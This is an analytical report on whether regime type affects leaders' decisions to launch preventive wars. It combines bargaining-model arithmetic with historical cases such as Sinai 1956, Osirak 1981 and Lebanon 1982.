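# Regime Type and the Domestic Politics of Launching Preventive War

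## Preventive war and the domestic cost of starting one

A preventive war is one that a state starts because its leaders expect a rival to grow stronger and would rather fight before that happens. The rival need not be about to attack. Historians find this reasoning behind decisions for war going back nearly three thousand years, and several theories of great-power conflict rest on it. Political scientists who study it have mostly looked at the balance of power between the two states, including how fast it is shifting, how far it will shift, and whether the weakening state could find allies or rearm instead. A smaller literature covers domestic politics in the weakening state. The leader who orders the attack may have to answer to voters, a legislature, a party committee or a group of generals, who may see little reason to fight a country that has not yet done them any harm.

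Scholars disagree about how much regime type affects whether leaders start preventive wars. Some hold that elected leaders rarely or never do. Others reply that democracies have started several and that the public went along. A third group thinks the distinction between democracy and autocracy is the wrong one to focus on, because some dictators have colleagues who can remove them and others do not. Comparing these positions takes some definitions and a little arithmetic to show where a leader's own political risk enters the decision.

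### Prevention and preemption

The political scientist Jack Levy defined preventive war in *Preventive War* (2011) as a strategy of using military force to forestall an adverse shift in power between two states. Its logic is "better now than later", and the dispute between the two governments is secondary.

Preemption is a first strike against an attack that leaders believe is imminent, made to gain the advantage of going first. According to Levy, preemptors do not want a war but think they have no choice, whereas preventers want one soon because they fear having to fight under worse conditions later.

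Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 is a reasonable example of preventive war. Russia was completing the trans-Siberian railway, enlarging its Far Eastern fleet and fortifying Port Arthur, all of which would make Russia harder to fight within a few years. Japan's leaders were hardly confident of victory; according to James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked at once.

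The usual example of preemption is Israel's strike on Egypt in June 1967, after Egyptian forces had moved into the Sinai. *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"* (Kurtulus, 2007) criticised the common description of the Six-Day War as preemptive. An essay published by the Carnegie Council cites a study by Dan Reiter that found only three preemptive wars in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea, and the Six-Day War.

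Levy's article also treats the First World War as a case of prevention. German generals thought they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they could no longer beat Russia and France together. Partly because one war can have both motives, Levy prefers to speak of a preventive motive rather than a kind of war. He could think of no case in which the motive was enough by itself to cause a war. (Fearon uses the 1904 war to illustrate a different point, that the Russians underrated the Japanese army and so refused to compromise.) Because the label is so well established, Levy keeps it for wars whose primary cause is the preventive motive, and that is the sense used here.

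### Why a promise does not help

Because war is destructive, some settlement would leave both states better off than fighting, whatever they expect to gain from it. A theory of war therefore has to explain why they don't agree on one. Fearon explains preventive war as a commitment problem. The rising state would promise to go easy on its rival later to avoid an attack now, but no higher authority can enforce that promise, and the state will have every reason to demand more once it is stronger. Both states can foresee this, so the promise is not credible when it is made.

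Fearon assumes that both states know exactly how strong they are and will be, and that neither is especially greedy, so the argument does not depend on either side misjudging the other. The declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. Fearon's illustration is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. Had Iraq gone on to take Saudi Arabia, it would not then have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to drive hard bargains with Washington.

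Robert Powell (2006) derived a general condition for how large a shift in power must be to cause war. Today, the rising state can offer at most everything there is to divide. For the future, it can credibly offer only what would be left after it took what it could win by force. If the total is less than the declining state can get by fighting now, there will be a war. This happens when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. For example, if both states are patient and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the rising state's chance of victory must jump by more than 25 percentage points before its rival prefers to attack.

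The condition can also fail because a rising state removes the reason to attack it. Fearon notes that such a state may do well to hand over or limit the sources of its new strength, if it can do so reliably.

### Adding a leader to the model

These models treat each state as a single actor that bears all the burdens of its wars and receives all the benefits, which is not true of leaders. The following version is about as simple as possible and puts a leader in charge of the declining state.

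A declining state, A, and a rising state, B, divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth F later. If A fights today, it wins with probability p1, and the winner takes both prizes. If A waits, its chance of winning a later war drops to p2. War reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB. If A starts the war, its leader also suffers a personal political penalty k, through lost votes, lost office or, in some countries, prison.

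- Fighting today is worth p1(1 + F) − cA − k to the leader.
- If A waits, the best B can do today is to hand over the whole of today's prize, worth 1.
- Later on, B could fight and expect F(1 − p2) − cB, and will not settle for less. That leaves A with F·p2 + cB at most.
- The best peace available is therefore worth 1 + F·p2 + cB.

Subtract one from the other, and war beats the best available peace when

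F(p1 − p2) > (1 − p1) + cA + cB + k.

The left side is what A loses by waiting. The term (1 − p1) appears because B can give A all of today's prize for certain, while a war wins it only with probability p1. The remaining terms are costs.

Suppose F = 1, p1 = 0.7, p2 = 0.1, and war costs each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth 1.3 − k and the best peace is worth 1.2, so the leader fights only if k is below 0.1. The case for war is weak even though the state's chance of winning falls drastically, from 0.7 to 0.1.

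In this example, a rather small k determines whether the leader attacks. One source of k is the risk of losing. Levy cites strong evidence that democratic leaders are more likely than authoritarian ones to be deposed after a losing war. Suppose A's leader values staying in office at 0.5, on the same scale as the prize, and A would lose the war with probability 0.3. If defeat always means removal, k is 0.15 and the leader keeps the peace. If the leader would survive half of all defeats, k is 0.075 and the leader attacks, even though the balance of power is the same.

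Domestic politics can also affect the decision through cA, the cost of war. Soldiers and taxpayers bear this cost, and the leader feels it only to the extent that they can make it felt. In the example, a leader who gives cA no weight will tolerate a k of up to 0.2, twice as much as before.

A leader who starts a war now bears its political costs, while the costs of delay, as Levy points out, can be passed on to successors. If the leader values later benefits at a fraction w of their full value, fighting is worth 0.6 + 0.7w before any political cost, and waiting is worth 1 + 0.2w. Below w = 0.8, the leader waits even if k is zero. Levy suggests that elected leaders might have short horizons because they face elections. But he also gives a reason to doubt that this settles the matter, which is that people tend to take larger gambles when they face a loss, and a leader watching the country decline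 faces one.

k can also be zero or negative. A successful war can make a leader popular, and a leader who expects to be overthrown and punished anyway may have little to lose by gambling on victory.

The inequality simplifies in two ways. It assumes the leader receives all of the state's winnings, which most leaders do not, and it treats k as fixed, although leaders work hard to reduce it. Levy mentions that German leaders in 1914 wanted a war but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. Fearon adds that part of the reason was domestic, since Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg worried that the Social Democrats might withdraw their support if Germany looked like the aggressor. Bethmann Hollweg was trying to keep k low even though Imperial Germany was not a full democracy.

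### Regime types

Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), define a regime as the set of formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders come from and who can constrain them. A regime can outlast any single ruler. In a democracy, voters can remove the leader in competitive elections. Autocracies lack that check, but they differ in who holds power. A ruling party, a council of officers or a royal family may choose the leader, while in a personalist dictatorship one person controls appointments and the security forces, so no insider can reliably block the ruler's decisions. Geddes and colleagues identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They separate military regimes from personalist ones because officers can usually restrain their leader better than a personalist ruler's followers can, even where the two have the same institutions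 on paper. Other researchers grade countries on a scale. *Democracy Report 2026*, an annual survey by the Swedish research institute V-Dem, counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Democracy Without Borders breaks these down into 31 liberal democracies, which have strong courts and legislatures as well as fair elections, 56 electoral democracies, 57 electoral autocracies, which hold unfair elections, and 35 closed autocracies. The United States, the country at the centre of most arguments about democracies and preventive war, dropped from liberal to electoral democracy in that edition, for the first time in more than fifty years.

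In terms of the inequality, scholars disagree about the size of k and how much of cA reaches the leader. Randall Schweller, in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), claimed that no democracy had ever started a preventive war, which implies that k is nearly always too large for elected leaders to start one. Levy thinks this claim is too strong, but finds it plausible that democracies are more constrained than other states. Scholars who reject Schweller's claim outright have to show that k was low in particular cases, or that leaders lowered it. Jessica Weeks, who classifies autocracies partly by whether insiders can punish the leader, expects k to vary so much among dictators that some are about as cautious as democratic leaders.

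Counting wars provides limited evidence about the effect of regime type, because a low k leads to war only when the other terms of the inequality are already close to balance. Neither presidents nor dictators attack when the shift in power is small, and nearly all leaders attack when the shift is enormous and the victim is weak. Only the cases in between are informative about regime type, and there are not many of them.

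### When the rival chooses to arm

So far B's rise has simply happened, like population growth. But rivals choose to bring about many of the shifts in power that governments fear most, typically by building nuclear weapons. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, by a Yale colleague of Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, describes a result of theirs that changes the argument for these cases.

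In the same example, suppose that B must choose whether to arm, that arming would cut A's later chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.1, and that A can see everything B does. If k is zero, A attacks when B arms. B then gets a war today, which is worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 to it. B can get at least that much without arming, because it could fight today anyway, and arming costs money. The threat of a preventive attack therefore deters B from arming, and there is no war.

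When the rival's own arming drives the shift in power, war requires uncertainty as well as a commitment problem. If A has only patchy intelligence, B may be tempted to arm in secret and hope to finish before A notices. A knows this and sometimes attacks on suspicion, so it will sometimes attack a country that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, where Iraq turned out to have no active nuclear programme.

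The threat works only if A's leader would carry it out, which depends partly on regime type. If everyone knows that k is above 0.1, B can arm openly and A will tolerate it. A state whose leaders face heavy political costs might therefore fight fewer wars even though more of its rivals arm. A state whose leaders face none might also fight few wars, because hardly any rivals dare to provoke it. Counting wars alone would not distinguish the two.

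### Wars and strikes

Governments can also act on the preventive motive without going to war, by launching a preventive strike, a limited attack that often targets a weapons programme. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007, and American officials debated striking North Korea's nuclear sites in 1994. Scholars disagree about whether to count such strikes as preventive wars.

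The choice of definition affects the argument about democracies. Schweller used the standard threshold of the Correlates of War project, a long-running data collection, which counts a conflict as a war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths. That rule excludes the 1981 raid and any other strike that leads to little fighting. A broader definition that included strikes would add two cases involving Israel, a democracy.

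There is a sensible argument for treating preventive strikes separately from preventive wars. A strike has a lower cA than a war and probably a lower k, so a public that tolerates an air raid might not tolerate an invasion. A strike also achieves less. According to Levy, leaders have to weigh how likely the target is to hit back, whether the attack will cripple the programme, and how soon the target could rebuild. If it could rebuild within a few years, the strike may not be worth the risk.

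The argument for counting limited strikes and full wars together is that leaders cannot choose the size of the conflict on their own. A target that answers with force can turn a limited strike into a full war, so a leader who orders a strike accepts some chance of that war and the political damage it would bring. This report therefore covers both kinds of attack and states the scale of each case where it affects the verdict.

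## The argument that democracies do not start preventive wars

Randall Schweller uses the 1,000-death threshold in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, the most systematic case for democratic restraint. Realism, which explains what states do mainly by their relative power, implies that a dominant state in decline should wage preventive war, yet some such states have let a rival overtake them peacefully. Schweller attributes the difference to the declining state's form of government. He argues that authoritarian leaders have usually preferred preventive war, while democracies have always chosen something else.

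### What the claim covers

*Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (Silverstone 2003) quotes Schweller's statement that only nondemocratic great powers have launched preventive wars, from Sparta's war on Athens to Nazi Germany's attack on the Soviet Union. For modern cases, Schweller cites the political scientist Michael Doyle's definition of liberal government, which requires that at least 30 per cent of men can vote and that women gain the vote within a generation of first demanding it. Some scholars would also require legal rights and a market economy, but Schweller reports that adding these criteria would not change the classification of any case.

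Schweller's evidence concerns great powers, although the article's abstract refers to democracies in general, and he discusses Israel separately as an apparent exception. The battle-death rule leaves few wars to study. The Correlates of War project counted 118 international wars between 1816 and 1980, of which 51 were "extrasystemic", mostly colonial. Schweller also excludes colonial conquest, on the ground that ruling a subject people is a different relationship from competing with another state.

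The most important limit is the opponent's strength. Schweller argues that democratic opinion and institutions work against preventive war on strong opponents, but not on weak ones. Congress authorised the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 by large majorities and the public consistently supported it, according to the Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War*, but Iraq was probably too weak for Schweller's claim to apply. The claim probably also excludes most wars that a superpower could start today.

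### Why voters and institutions might prevent it

The oldest part of the explanation is Immanuel Kant's argument in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that citizens who must consent to a war will hesitate, because they will fight it, pay for it and live among the ruins. A monarch, he argued, can go to war without giving up even a banquet. Schweller mentions conscription, taxes and deaths in his version. Voters who can remove a leader make that leader bear the full cost of the war to the country, which is cA in the inequality above.

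Silverstone objects that the argument about cost applies to every war. Democracies have fought many wars, and the statistical studies available to Schweller mostly found that they fight about as often as other states, though hardly ever against each other. If cost alone deterred voters, it would have deterred them from those wars too, so the argument has to identify something particular to preventive war.

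One possible explanation is that it is hard to justify a present war with a forecast. A government proposing a preventive war has no attack to point to, so it has to persuade people that the rival will keep growing, that it will misuse its strength, and that no alliance, treaty or change of regime will help in the meantime. In a widely read 1946 book, the strategist William Borden called the preventive argument defeatist, since nobody knows what hopes time may fulfil. Even a leader whose forecast is right gets no credit for it, because nobody can see that the war prevented a later and worse one.

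In the worked example, A's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.1, and the leader attacks if the political cost k is below 0.1. Suppose the voters agree with the leader about everything except the forecast, and think A would still have a 0.3 chance later on. They then think A loses only 0.4 by waiting, which is less than the 0.5 on the other side of the inequality. They regard the war as a mistake even before counting k, so a leader who starts it should expect k to be large. They would agree with the leader only if they put A's later chance below 0.2.

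Preventive war is even harder to justify to the public when, as in Fearon's account, the danger is a worse bargain rather than an invasion, because few people will be willing to die for better terms in ten years' time. Leaders therefore have a reason to tell the public that war is inevitable, which is a stronger claim than the theory requires and easier to doubt.

Autocrats face the same uncertainty. Otto von Bismarck, who answered to a king, refused to fight a war merely because it might be inevitable later, arguing that no one can see "Providence's cards". Democratic leaders must also convince people outside the small group that makes the decision.

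Schweller also thinks that a democracy's policies must in the end conform to its society's moral values, and that citizens of states founded on individual liberty find it repugnant to kill people on the assumption that future safety requires it. The wording follows Bernard Brodie, a founder of American nuclear strategy, who wrote in 1959 that preventive war meant the unprovoked slaughter of millions on an assumption nobody could prove. He doubted that Americans could accept it and then return to ordinary life. Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the period, called preventive war "abhorrent to democratic public opinion".

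There are reasons to be careful with this moral argument. Brodie and Morgenthau were writing when the war under discussion was an American attack on the Soviet Union, probably with nuclear weapons, and people who recoil from that might accept a smaller preventive war. Western moral thought has not always condemned prevention, either. Schweller notes that classic just war doctrine allowed it.

Morgenthau's account also implies that leaders could get around the public's objection to preventive war, which does not help the argument. He thought the public could accept war only "as a natural catastrophe or as the evil deed of another nation". A leader can satisfy such a public by waiting for an evil deed, or finding one, and then fighting the war that the leader wanted for preventive reasons. The norm would then affect what leaders say more than what they do. Brodie's view allows for something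 similar. In the passage that Levy quotes, Brodie expected Americans to support really bold action only out of "great anger or great fright", and thought that a sudden rise in the adversary's strength would not frighten them enough, though presumably something else might.

The moral argument also fits badly with the limits of the claim. Schweller expects democratic opinion to resist only attacks on strong states, but an unprovoked attack on a weak state is no more ethical. The electorates of Britain and France tolerated a good deal of colonial conquest. Expected losses in lives and money explain this pattern better than conscience does, since attackers lose less in wars against weak opponents. If such losses are the main reason for restraint, democracies should show less of it as the opponent gets weaker or as weapons reduce the attacker's losses.

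Legislatures can turn voters' reluctance into an actual obstacle to war. How well they do so depends on the constitution, and Silverstone reports that Schweller is cautious on this point. In a parliamentary system the cabinet normally controls a majority, so a vote on war is often a formality unless the governing party splits. An American president may face a Congress run by the other party. A leader who goes to war after losing a vote risks losing office as well as popularity, which sharply increases k.

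Debate also takes away secrecy. Alfred Vagts, a historian of diplomacy and military affairs, described the argument for preventive action as "basically aristocratic", since noblemen had proposed it and considered it in secret councils, and had seldom brought it before the public. George Kennan, the diplomat who devised the American policy of containing the Soviet Union, thought that preventive war needed secret deliberation, flexibility and speed. He thought the separation of powers made this impossible in the United States, because too many people in different branches of government would have to take part. Kennan's point is separate from the one about costs, because it would hold even if every member of Congress wanted the war.

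Losing secrecy can prevent a war even when the leader faces no political penalty, because the target can use the warning to mobilise, disperse its weapons or look for allies. Suppose in the worked example that months of open debate cut A's chance of winning today from 0.7 to 0.6. A now loses 0.5 by waiting, but the terms against attacking total 0.6, so even a leader with no domestic worries would not attack. Even a fall to 0.65 would remove the advantage of attacking. The warning would matter little to a much stronger attacker, which again suggests that the argument applies mainly to wars between near equals.

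None of these writers went quite as far as Schweller, with the possible exception of Vagts, who called preventive war "taboo" for a democracy. Cordell Hull, Franklin Roosevelt's secretary of state, made the weaker and probably more defensible claim that democracies do not engage in preventive attacks "except with great difficulty".

### What a declining democracy does instead

Schweller argues that democracies avoid preventive war and also predicts how a declining state will respond, given its own regime and its rival's.

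| Declining state | Rising state | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Democracy | Accommodation |
| Democracy | Autocracy | Defensive alliance, or internal balancing |
| Autocracy | Democracy | Preventive war, or a defensive alliance |
| Autocracy | Autocracy | Preventive war, or a defensive alliance |

Accommodation means giving the rising state more of what it wants and accepting its new position. Internal balancing means building up one's own armed forces. Schweller does not expect autocracies to accommodate anyone, and he allows that a democracy might attack an autocratic challenger if it expects a short war with few losses.

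The commitment problem may explain why democracies treat democratic and autocratic challengers differently. If democracies find each other's promises easier to believe, they have less to fear from being overtaken by one another. Levy argues, without reference to regime type, that a declining state is more likely to attack when it expects the rising one to exploit its new strength. Britain's peaceful acceptance of American predominance at the end of the nineteenth century is the obvious example of democratic accommodation, although the width of the Atlantic and stronger rivals closer to home must have made it easier.

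Internal balancing, like preventive war, is difficult because voters dislike paying for it. Schweller quotes the British prime minister Stanley Baldwin, who told the House of Commons that he could think of nothing more certain to lose him an election than a campaign for rearmament against Germany. On this theory, then, declining democracies should rely heavily on alliances, in which other countries share the cost.

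These predictions provide a more useful test than the claim about war, because a democracy's response to every power shift it faces can be checked, whether or not there is a war. But they are hard to apply when several rivals are rising at once. In 1902 Britain allied with Japan, a rising power that was not a democracy. The alliance fits the table if the challenger was Russia, but not if it was Japan.

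### How much a record of none proves

Even if Schweller is right that no democracy has started a preventive war, that could be weaker evidence than it sounds. There were hardly any democratic great powers between Athens and the nineteenth century, so that period provides almost no test of the claim. From about 1870 to 1945 the democratic great powers were Britain, France and the United States, with Italy before Mussolini and Weimar Germany as doubtful cases. The United States was rising for most of those years, so it had little reason to fight a preventive war.

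The strength of the evidence depends on the share of opportunities for preventive war that democracies had. An opportunity is an occasion when a great power was losing ground to a rival it had some real chance of beating. Theodore Roosevelt identified one in 1897, when he said that if he were an Englishman he would seize the first chance to crush the German navy. Britain did not do so, which supports Schweller's argument, but there may not be many such cases.

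Suppose that historians agree on ten preventive wars and that autocracies started all of them. If democracies had 10 per cent of the opportunities and were just as willing to attack, there would be a 90 per cent chance that an autocracy started any given war. The chance that autocracies started all ten would be 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the record would not be strong evidence that democracies are less willing to attack. If democracies had 25 per cent of the opportunities, the chance would fall to about 6 per cent, and luck would start to look like a poor explanation.

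The same arithmetic applies to the weaker claim that democracies do start preventive wars, but only half as often as autocracies when given the opportunity.

| Democracies' share of opportunities | Chance of none in ten wars, if equally willing | Chance of none in ten wars, if half as willing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 35 per cent | 58 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 6 per cent | 21 per cent |

If democracies never attack, the chance of a record with no democratic attacks is 100 per cent. At a 10 per cent share, that record is less than three times as likely under "never" as under "no difference". At 25 per cent it is about eighteen times as likely, which is a substantial difference, but still less than five times as likely under "never" as under "half as willing". Such a record can make equal willingness look unlikely long before it can establish that democratic attacks are impossible, which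 is a good reason to prefer Levy's probabilistic version, in which democracies are more constrained than other states, to the absolute one.

There have been too few preventive wars to rule out coincidence. If democracies' share is 10 per cent, it would take 29 preventive wars, none of them started by a democracy, to bring the probability of a coincidence below 5 per cent. The Correlates of War list has only 67 interstate wars of any kind from 1816 to 1980.

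The ten hypothetical wars are also not independent pieces of evidence. Silverstone names the rulers and states most often cited as preventers as Louis XIV, Frederick the Great, Napoleon, Kaiser Wilhelm, Hitler and Imperial Japan. Three of these six come from Prussia and the Germany that Prussia built. The country's exposure to strong neighbours on two sides might explain its wars as well as its regimes do.

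Geography raises a similar doubt about the democracies. Melvin Small and David Singer, who ran the Correlates of War project, had already explained the lack of wars between democracies by noting how few democracies shared a border after 1816. Water separated Britain and the United States from nearly every serious rival, so a preventive war would usually have required landing an army on a hostile coast, which would discourage any government.

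### Autocracies that let a rival rise

Schweller admits that autocracies do not always start preventive wars. When Austria and Prussia went to war in 1866, France was ruled by an emperor, Napoleon III. The winner was likely to unite the loose German confederation under its own leadership and become a much more dangerous neighbour. France stayed out, and four years later it fought Prussia, which had won, and lost.

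Some declining autocracies have kept the peace. Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, points out that tsarist Russia responded peacefully to its economic decline relative to Germany in the 1870s and 1880s. Such cases do not contradict Schweller, who says that only autocracies start preventive wars, not that all declining autocracies do. But they make democratic restraint weaker evidence for his claim. If autocracies attacked on half of their opportunities and democracies were just as likely to attack, the chance of ten democratic opportunities passing without a war would be about one in a thousand. If autocracies attacked on only a fifth, the chance would be about 11 per cent.

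Cases like these also mean that something other than regime type decides whether an autocracy attacks, and the same factor might stop democracies from attacking. Lee thinks it is military strategy. A declining state with a "maneuver" strategy plans to get around or through the enemy's line and cut off its command, and can hope for a quick victory with few losses. A state with an "attrition" strategy plans to wear the enemy down in frontal battles, and can expect a long war with heavy losses. Maneuver also makes diplomacy more likely to fail. It depends on surprise, so the rising state underestimates the danger and concedes too little to prevent war. In a survey of twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945, Lee found that the declining state's strategy correctly predicted war or peace in the large majority of cases. Twelve cases are few, and it can be hard to classify an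 army's strategy without being influenced by the outcome.

Other theories of preventive war also leave out regime type. Dale Copeland's theory, as Lee summarises it, holds that when there are several great powers, a declining state will attack only if it has marked military superiority, because otherwise the war will drag on and bystanders will gain from it. Britain, with its small army, almost never had such superiority over a power on the European mainland. By this reasoning, Britain would have kept the peace in most cases even under an absolute monarch.

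Comparing only democracies and autocracies with similar armies and strategies could hide part of what Schweller is trying to measure. Britain's army was small partly because Parliament and the taxpayers wanted it small, and if open debate makes surprise harder, democracies may end up with strategies of attrition for political reasons. Regime type would then affect the decision through p1 and cA, before any leader considers k.

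Debate and surprise are less closely linked than Kennan's argument suggests, however. Surprise in Lee's sense mostly concerns where the attack will come, and a parliament can vote for war without knowing that. France had been at war with Germany for eight months when the Germans broke through in May 1940, yet it still expected the main attack elsewhere.

Schweller's finding therefore better supports the claim that democracies tend not to start preventive wars than the claim that they never do. Judging how strong the tendency is requires looking at cases in which a democracy could have attacked with a fair chance of success but declined to. Records of what those governments discussed, including the reasons officials gave one another in private, are better evidence of its strength than the number of wars.

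## The argument that democracies do start preventive wars

Levy (2008) made the best-known case against Schweller's rule in *Preventive War and Democratic Politics*, a presidential address to the International Studies Association. Levy argued that democratic governments have adopted preventive strategies and that democratic publics have supported them. The invasion of Iraq had made this easier to believe than in 1992, but much of the evidence is older and comes from Israel, which has more than once attacked a neighbour that was not about to attack it.

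### What would count as a counterexample

One clear case is enough to refute the claim that democracies never start preventive wars. The attacker has to be a democracy, the fighting has to be large enough to count as a war, the opponent has to be strong enough for Schweller's rule to apply, and the leaders must have acted for preventive reasons. Israel's attack on Egypt in October 1956 meets the first three conditions without much trouble. Israel held competitive elections, the war killed well over 1,000 soldiers, and Egypt had more than ten times as many people as Israel.

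Motive is hard to judge because leaders usually have several. If the preventive motive must be enough to cause the war by itself, Levy knows of no war that qualifies. That test excludes Sinai, but it also excludes Germany in 1914 and every other autocratic case, so Schweller's finding would be true only because there were no preventive wars at all. If the motive only has to be necessary, meaning that the war would not have happened without it, Sinai has a good claim to count, along with most of the wars that autocrats started. A critic can't apply the strict test to elected leaders and the loose one to autocrats.

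Levy uses the Sinai war to show how the label "preventive war" can mislead, since other conditions were also necessary for it to happen. On this reading, Sinai is good evidence that a democracy can act on preventive reasoning, but it is not a pure case of preventive war.

Levy also disputes the claim that democratic publics find prevention repugnant. If they did, leaders would hide their preventive reasons for war. Instead, American leaders made popular fear of an Iraqi nuclear weapon a primary rationale for war in 1991 and 2003. Preventive arguments help leaders win support because they turn a distant dispute into a question of the listener's own safety and can't be disproved before the fighting starts. They may also be persuasive because people, according to evidence Levy cites, discount future gains more than future losses. A warning about what the country will lose in ten years therefore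 keeps more of its force than a promise about what it will gain.

A leader's public case for a war is weak evidence of the leader's motive, though. A government could fight for territory and advertise the war as preventive because that is more popular. Such a war would count against the idea that voters reject prevention on principle, but it would not be a preventive war. A government can also fight a preventive war and advertise it as something else, and something like this happened in 1956.

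### Sinai, 1956

In September 1955 Egypt's prime minister, Gamal Abdel Nasser, announced that Czechoslovakia would supply his army with Soviet weapons, including jet fighters, bombers and tanks. Mordechai Bar-On, who had worked for the Israeli chief of staff, later traced the war to this deal. A review of his book in Middle East Quarterly mentions the apprehension the deal caused among Israel's senior officers over the following months. Egyptian crews would need time to learn to use the equipment, so Israel would remain the stronger side for a time.

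Israel's leaders also thought a "second round" against the Arab states was inevitable, and, according to Levy, they had failed to get matching weapons from France or the United States. MIT's *Cascon Case SIN*, an entry in a database of conflicts, adds two grievances: the Arab economic blockade and the failure of Washington and London to guarantee Israel's security.

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister and defence minister, at first failed to get cabinet approval for a war. In December 1955 he proposed seizing the Straits of Tiran, the sea route to Israel's southern port, which Egypt had closed to Israeli ships. Ministers understood that this would probably start a general war with Egypt, and a majority, led by the foreign minister, Moshe Sharett, turned it down. Ben-Gurion forced Sharett out of the foreign ministry the following June.

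In July 1956 Nasser nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, and Britain and France began looking for a way to take the canal back. Israeli, French and British representatives met in secret at Sèvres, outside Paris, from 22 to 24 October. According to the Israeli journal Azure, they agreed that Israeli paratroopers would land in the Sinai and that Britain and France would order both armies away from the canal, then occupy the canal when Egypt refused.

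Ben-Gurion negotiated the plan with the help of Moshe Dayan, the chief of staff, and Shimon Peres, the senior official in the defence ministry, and told only a handful of close colleagues. He put it to the full cabinet only on 28 October, when the army was already calling up reservists. The ministers from Mapam, a left-wing party in the coalition, objected but stayed in the government. Israel attacked the next day. British and French aircraft joined in on 31 October, and their troops landed by the canal on 5 November (Golani 2010, *The Sinai War and Suez Crisis, 1956-7*).

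The allies made the war much more attractive to Israel. They would destroy much of the Egyptian air force, and French squadrons would protect Israeli cities, which raised Israel's chance of winning and lowered its expected losses. France had also begun to deliver large quantities of arms to Israel that summer, so the expected shift in power was smaller in October 1956 than it had looked the previous winter, when the cabinet refused to fight. This fits poorly with a purely preventive explanation. Both sides of the inequality had fallen, but the costs of attacking had probably fallen further.

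The Israeli government hardly used the preventive argument in public. *Israel's way to the 1956 war* quotes its stated justification, the "mini-war which the Arab rulers have waged against us for eight years", meaning cross-border raids. Many scholars have accepted that explanation, but *The domestic sources of Israel's decision to launch the 1956 Sinai campaign* (2015) argues that domestic politics mattered as much as any foreign threat. In its account, mass immigration between 1948 and 1951 had caused a severe economic crisis, and Ben-Gurion, the bosses of his Mapai party and the army came to agree that a war would help each of them. If this is right, Ben-Gurion's political cost of initiation, k, was negative. Sinai would then be a weaker example of preventive war, but stronger evidence against the view that elected leaders always suffer politically for starting wars.

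*Democracy and Preventive War* (Levy and Gochal 2001) tests Schweller's rule in detail against Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign. Sinai deserves that attention more than the other Israeli cases because it was a full-scale war against a larger neighbour, and because the preventive motive, even if it was not the only one, explains why Israel's leaders had already wanted war for a year when Britain and France offered to help.

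The political consequences depended mostly on how the war went. Britain's prime minister, Anthony Eden, halted the operation under American pressure, denied to Parliament that he had known of Israel's plans, and resigned in January 1957. Ben-Gurion also had to give way. According to the Washington Institute, President Eisenhower pressed Israel to leave the Sinai, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles threatened sanctions in February 1957. But Israel's army had won, and Ben-Gurion's party, Mapai, rose from 40 seats to 47 at the next election in 1959.

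### The Osirak reactor, 1981

Iraq bought a research reactor from France in the 1970s, and Israel's leaders feared that it would produce material for a bomb. They tried slower methods for several years. Israeli diplomats lobbied the French government, and most historians think Israeli agents blew up reactor parts awaiting shipment from a French port in 1979.

In October 1980 the cabinet approved Prime Minister Menachem Begin's proposal for an air raid by ten votes to six. His deputy, Yigael Yadin, opposed it, as did the heads of military intelligence and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Some ministers would have preferred more sabotage. The cabinet left the date to Begin and a few others. Begin chose 10 May 1981, but postponed the raid after Shimon Peres, the opposition leader, heard about the plan and sent him a private letter asking him to drop it. Peres kept the plan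 secret even though he was campaigning against Begin in an election. On 7 June, three weeks before polling day, Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician.

The election might have been a reason to delay. Levy suggests that elected leaders have short horizons and tend to leave future dangers to their successors. But Begin was afraid to leave the reactor to Peres, whom he expected not to act. Suppose a successful raid was worth 1 to Begin, he had an even chance of winning by his own estimate, and he could carry out the raid equally well after a win. Waiting was then worth 0.5, so he should have waited only if bombing before the vote carried an expected political penalty above 0.5. If he had been 90 per cent sure of winning, a penalty just over 0.1 would have justified waiting. A close election can therefore lead a leader who cares about the danger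 and distrusts the opposition to act sooner.

Begin's government also justified hurrying by saying that the reactor would soon contain radioactive fuel and that bombing it then would spread fallout over Baghdad. Richard Wilson, a physicist who inspected the ruins in December 1982, rejected that claim.

Foreign governments reacted badly to the raid. Bass (2015), in *A Surprise Out of Zion?*, lists the Reagan and Eisenhower administrations as governments that Israel caught by surprise. The Reagan administration supported a unanimous UN Security Council resolution against Israel, according to *Preventive Wars* in The National Interest. The raid was popular in Israel. Begin's party, Likud, beat Labour by 48 seats to 47, though nobody can show that the raid made the difference.

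### Lebanon, Syria and North Korea

Israel's invasion of Lebanon in June 1982 was certainly a war, and Schweller himself cites work on its preventive aspects. The Palestine Liberation Organisation had built up artillery and rockets in southern Lebanon, but Israel's defence minister, Ariel Sharon, also wanted to drive out Syrian forces and help an ally win the Lebanese presidency. It is a doubtful case of preventive war because the aim was to reshape Lebanon as much as to stop a rival's growth.

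Israel's cabinet rejected Sharon's plan for a large invasion of Lebanon in December 1981. In June 1982, after gunmen shot Israel's ambassador in London, ministers approved an operation to push the PLO about 40 kilometres back from the border, but the army was soon outside Beirut. In August Begin told an audience of officers that a country need not wait until it has no choice, and that a war of choice might kill far fewer people than a later one. Few elected leaders have defended preventive reasoning so openly. The public did not accept this argument for long. Huge protests broke out after Israel's Lebanese allies massacred Palestinian refugees in September, and a commission of inquiry led to Sharon's removal as defence minister.

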